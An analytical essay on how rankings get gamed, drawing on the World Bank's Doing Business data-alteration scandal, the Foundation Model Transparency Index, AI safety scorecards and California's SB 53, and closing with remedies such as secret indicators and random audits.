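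Leaders set public targets for their country's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. Vladimir Putin, for example, wanted Russia to climb from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 governments had committees that used the index's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with a committee made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with a committee also gained more places per reform, about 1.03 compared with 0.55.

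Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees chose reforms strategically to improve their countries' ranks. This is plausible, but their list of committees that existed in 2015 doesn't show when each one started. Some governments may have set up a committee because they were already reforming.

Isolating the effect of the ranking itself is harder, because the World Bank had published the underlying data for several years before 2006. Doshi and colleagues looked at four measures of how hard it is to start a business. After allowing for existing trends, they found that two improved faster once the ranking appeared. Cost fell by about an extra 5%, and the number of procedures by about an extra 2%. Both estimates narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

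An experiment gives clearer evidence that investors paid attention. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. They told some that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business and others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. On a seven-point scale, those told 130th were about 1.1 points less willing to recommend investing than those told 30th, and 1.0 point less than those given no rank. Being told 30th made no clear difference compared with being given no rank, so a government may gain more by escaping a bad rank than by earning a good one.

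Climbing the World Bank's ranking didn't necessarily make life easier for firms, because the ranking relied heavily on formal rules. A government could shorten the official procedure and get full credit even if firms waited as long as before. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with the World Bank's own surveys, in which some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. They compare the reforms to teaching to the test, though they don't judge whether the reforms were good.

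### How Doing Business ended

The scandal that ended the Doing Business ranking began inside the World Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm the Bank hired to investigate. In October 2017, a draft of the 2018 edition showed China falling from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's rank, and the Bank's leaders were negotiating with member countries over a capital increase.

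Senior managers had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data added, which would have lifted it to 70th. They also considered using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai. In the end, staff looked for figures they could plausibly defend changing and altered three of them, which added just under one point to China's score and put the country back in 78th place.

Two years later, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan on the list of most improved countries. Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten improvers but was left out, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. Such errors could also spread to other indices that used Doing Business figures, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index.

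The investigators found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, was directly involved in the effort to raise China's rank. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

In December 2020, the World Bank tried to repair the ranking. It published corrections for four countries, announced an outside review of the method and said it still planned to release the next edition (World Bank, 2020). It discontinued the ranking in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

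The Bank, not the countries it rated, had altered the data, and Machen and colleagues say that their report does not imply improper conduct by any government official. As the ranking became more important to governments, the Bank's managers had more reason to care who did well. The Bank also sold advice to countries, and after a disappointing result for Saudi Arabia, its staff worked to give Doing Business more attention in the country's advisory contracts. SaferAI's help with G42's framework created a similar conflict on a much smaller scale. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 report, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events justified his concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

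### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Gaming works differently when an index measures disclosure, because a company that publishes something useful to gain a point is doing what the index was meant to encourage. Stanford CRFM, for example, created the Foundation Model Transparency Index partly to encourage developers to share more information. The index's average score rose by 21 points in the second edition and fell by 17 in the third, but the method changed both times.

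| Edition | Average out of 100 | Developers | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Index team |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Same 100 | Developers |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | Seven developers; index team for the other six |

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to report on themselves. This alone would probably have raised scores, because developers can find their own documents more easily than outsiders can. But developers also changed their conduct, publishing new information related to 16.6 indicators on average. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, although AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one.

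The third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), changed more. Its team made some indicators stricter because earlier editions had awarded points for useless disclosures, such as a statement that a language model can generate text. It also scored four companies that were not in the 2024 edition: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Judging by the published scores and group averages, the other nine companies averaged about 49, so the four additions account for roughly half of the fall in the average from 58. This estimate does not account for the five developers that left the index.

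The other half reflects both stricter indicators and real changes in conduct. AI21 Labs published figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, a clear step back. Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret because the company submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the later edition scored one of its closed models instead of an open one. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so the index can't show how much of the overall fall reflects conduct.

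The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 of the 19 developers contacted in 2024 to 7 of the 23 contacted in 2025. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

The index seems to have changed what some companies disclose. In the earlier study of White House commitments, most of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they secured their models' weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers described their measures, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ. A description also doesn't show that the measures work, but it gives outsiders something specific to ask about.

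One new rule could encourage secrecy. A developer can generally earn a point without disclosing the information if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. This is fair to companies that depend on a cloud provider, but it also means a company loses no points by agreeing to such a contract.

### Have AI safety scorecards changed any policies?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He cited as evidence that more than half of the companies had answered it, after little initial interest. Axios reports no specific policy that a company changed because of its grade. Participation is also mixed evidence, since xAI stopped answering.

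Timing can make a rating look more influential than it was. In October 2024, SaferAI's founder told Chow that he hoped xAI would publish something on risk management within six months. xAI published a draft framework four months later. But xAI had promised such a framework at the Seoul summit, before SaferAI rated the company, and the deadline fell in the month the draft appeared. The rating may have added pressure, but xAI already had a reason to publish.

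Bommasani and colleagues describe two studies that tested such links more carefully. In one, Kogen (2022) examined a ranking of technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She read the publisher's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had influenced companies.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested three face recognition systems a year after an audit had publicised large differences in their accuracy between demographic groups. The differences had shrunk considerably, but two systems that the first audit had not covered showed differences about as large as the original three had in that audit. Five systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two new ones give some idea of what might have happened without publicity. A safety scorecard could use the same design whenever it adds a company, by comparing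 the new company with similar ones it has rated for years.

### Promises that are both scored and enforceable

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

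The following example applies the earlier five-level scale for independent testing to three invented firms.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written promise | Everything required for level 4, including at least 20 working days for testers | An outside test for at least one severe risk | "May consider" outside testing |
| Level for its commitment | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| What it did | Had every severe risk tested, but gave testers 15 days | Had one risk tested in 5 days | No outside test |
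| Broke its own framework? | Yes | No | No |

Firm A did the most testing and is the only one that risks a fine. Its lawyers might advise it to replace "20 working days" with "adequate time", which would reduce its legal risk but lower its level to 3. A scorecard of commitments would then show a decline even though the firm's testing had not changed.

The fines themselves create only a weak incentive to be vague. SB 53 counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. Suppose a company makes 40 precise promises, each with a 5% chance per year of leading to a maximum fine. Its expected cost is 40 × 0.05 × $1 million = $2 million a year, which it might accept in return for a better reputation. It may lose more if customers leave or if people use the violation as evidence in a lawsuit.

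Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 developers published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. The researchers suggest that reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely, so a fear of being sued could explain the difference. But capability results also help to sell a product, so companies might publish more of them even without that fear.

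It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it attributed the change to competition, not liability.

Enforcement also makes a promise more believable, because the company has more reason to keep it. An enforceable level 3 may therefore be a better guide to future conduct than an unenforceable level 5. Scorecards can reduce the reward for vagueness by giving full marks to a precise rule with a stated exception, such as "at least 20 working days, or we will publish the reason within a week". Firm A could have tested for 15 days and still followed that rule by publishing its reason in time. Lawmakers can help by setting minimum requirements for what a framework contains. The EU's code of practice partly does this by requiring signatories to give regulators frameworks that meet specified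 criteria.

### Remedies and their costs

A publisher can make gaming harder by keeping some indicators secret until it has collected the evidence. Suppose most companies score 0.3 points lower on the secret indicators than on the announced ones, but one company scores 4.2 on the announced indicators and 2.9 on the secret ones. Its gap is 1.0 points larger than most, which suggests that it prepared for the announced indicators, although the difference could be chance if there are only a few secret ones.

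Secret indicators work only once, and companies can't use them as targets. Bommasani and colleagues think that clear targets help employees who want their company to be more open, so most indicators should stay public. The publisher should deposit the secret ones with a third party in advance, to prove that it didn't choose them after seeing which companies would do badly.

Auditing a random sample of promises tests what companies do, and costs less than checking every promise. If a company has broken 10 of its 60 promises, an auditor who checks 8 at random has a 79% chance of finding at least one broken promise. If it has broken only one, the chance is 13%. The auditor should always check the few most important promises and choose the rest at random. The main drawbacks are the time the audit takes and the need for confidential records, which a company can refuse to share unless the law requires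 it.

Publishing indicator ratings without a headline number reduces the reward for small gains. A change of less than one point moved China seven places, and without an overall rank, staff would have had much less reason to change its data. The drawback is that fewer people may pay attention to the ratings. Doshi and colleagues quote a World Bank staff report from 2005: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". But the small extra effect they found after 2006 suggests that dropping the rank might weaken the ratings' influence less than the Bank's staff expected. Business Ready, the Bank's replacement for Doing Business, scores countries by topic but does not rank them overall.

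Giving companies a right to correct their scores fixes mistakes and can bring out new evidence. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 transparency indicators, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points. The process takes a lot of work and favours companies with staff to spare. A publisher should give every company the same deadline, accept only evidence, and show the scores before and after corrections. It should also keep complaints away from managers who have other business with the company. Chinese officials complained about the World Bank's Doing Business report directly to the bank's president, who was also overseeing negotiations over the bank's capital.

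These measures mostly address gaming by the rated companies. To prevent its own staff from altering results, a publisher can lock the data after its normal review, record the reason for every later change and have an outsider check the record. This costs much less than auditing companies. World Bank staff reported the changes internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the edition with the altered China data came out.

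### Is an imperfect score better than none?

SaferAI's founder defends its ratings as a way to "fill a hole" until governments do their own assessments. Without scorecards, many customers and investors would rely on what companies say about themselves, because few would read a dozen safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company commits to a measure, competitors find it harder to call the measure impractical. Publishers can also improve a flawed index. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Human Development Index, which changed several times, largely in response to academic criticism, and remains one of the most trusted indices of its kind.

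The main argument against publishing is that a flawed score can falsely reassure people. A customer might take a first-place ranking as proof that a product is safe, or a regulator might postpone an inspection because of a good grade. In the Doing Business experiment, investors changed their recommendations because of a rank that was often a poor guide to how long firms actually waited for permits.

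The same experiment suggests that false assurance may be the smaller effect, since a bad rank discouraged investors more clearly than a good one encouraged them. This difference shrank when Doshi and colleagues adjusted for the investors' backgrounds, and people may treat AI safety scores differently. No developer currently has an overall grade above C+ from the Future of Life Institute, so the grades offer little reassurance. False assurance would be a greater danger if several companies reached an A by rewriting their policies.

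Whether a rough score does more good than harm depends on what readers would use without it. It helps a buyer who would have relied on advertising, but it could leave the public worse off if a government accepts it instead of an inspection.
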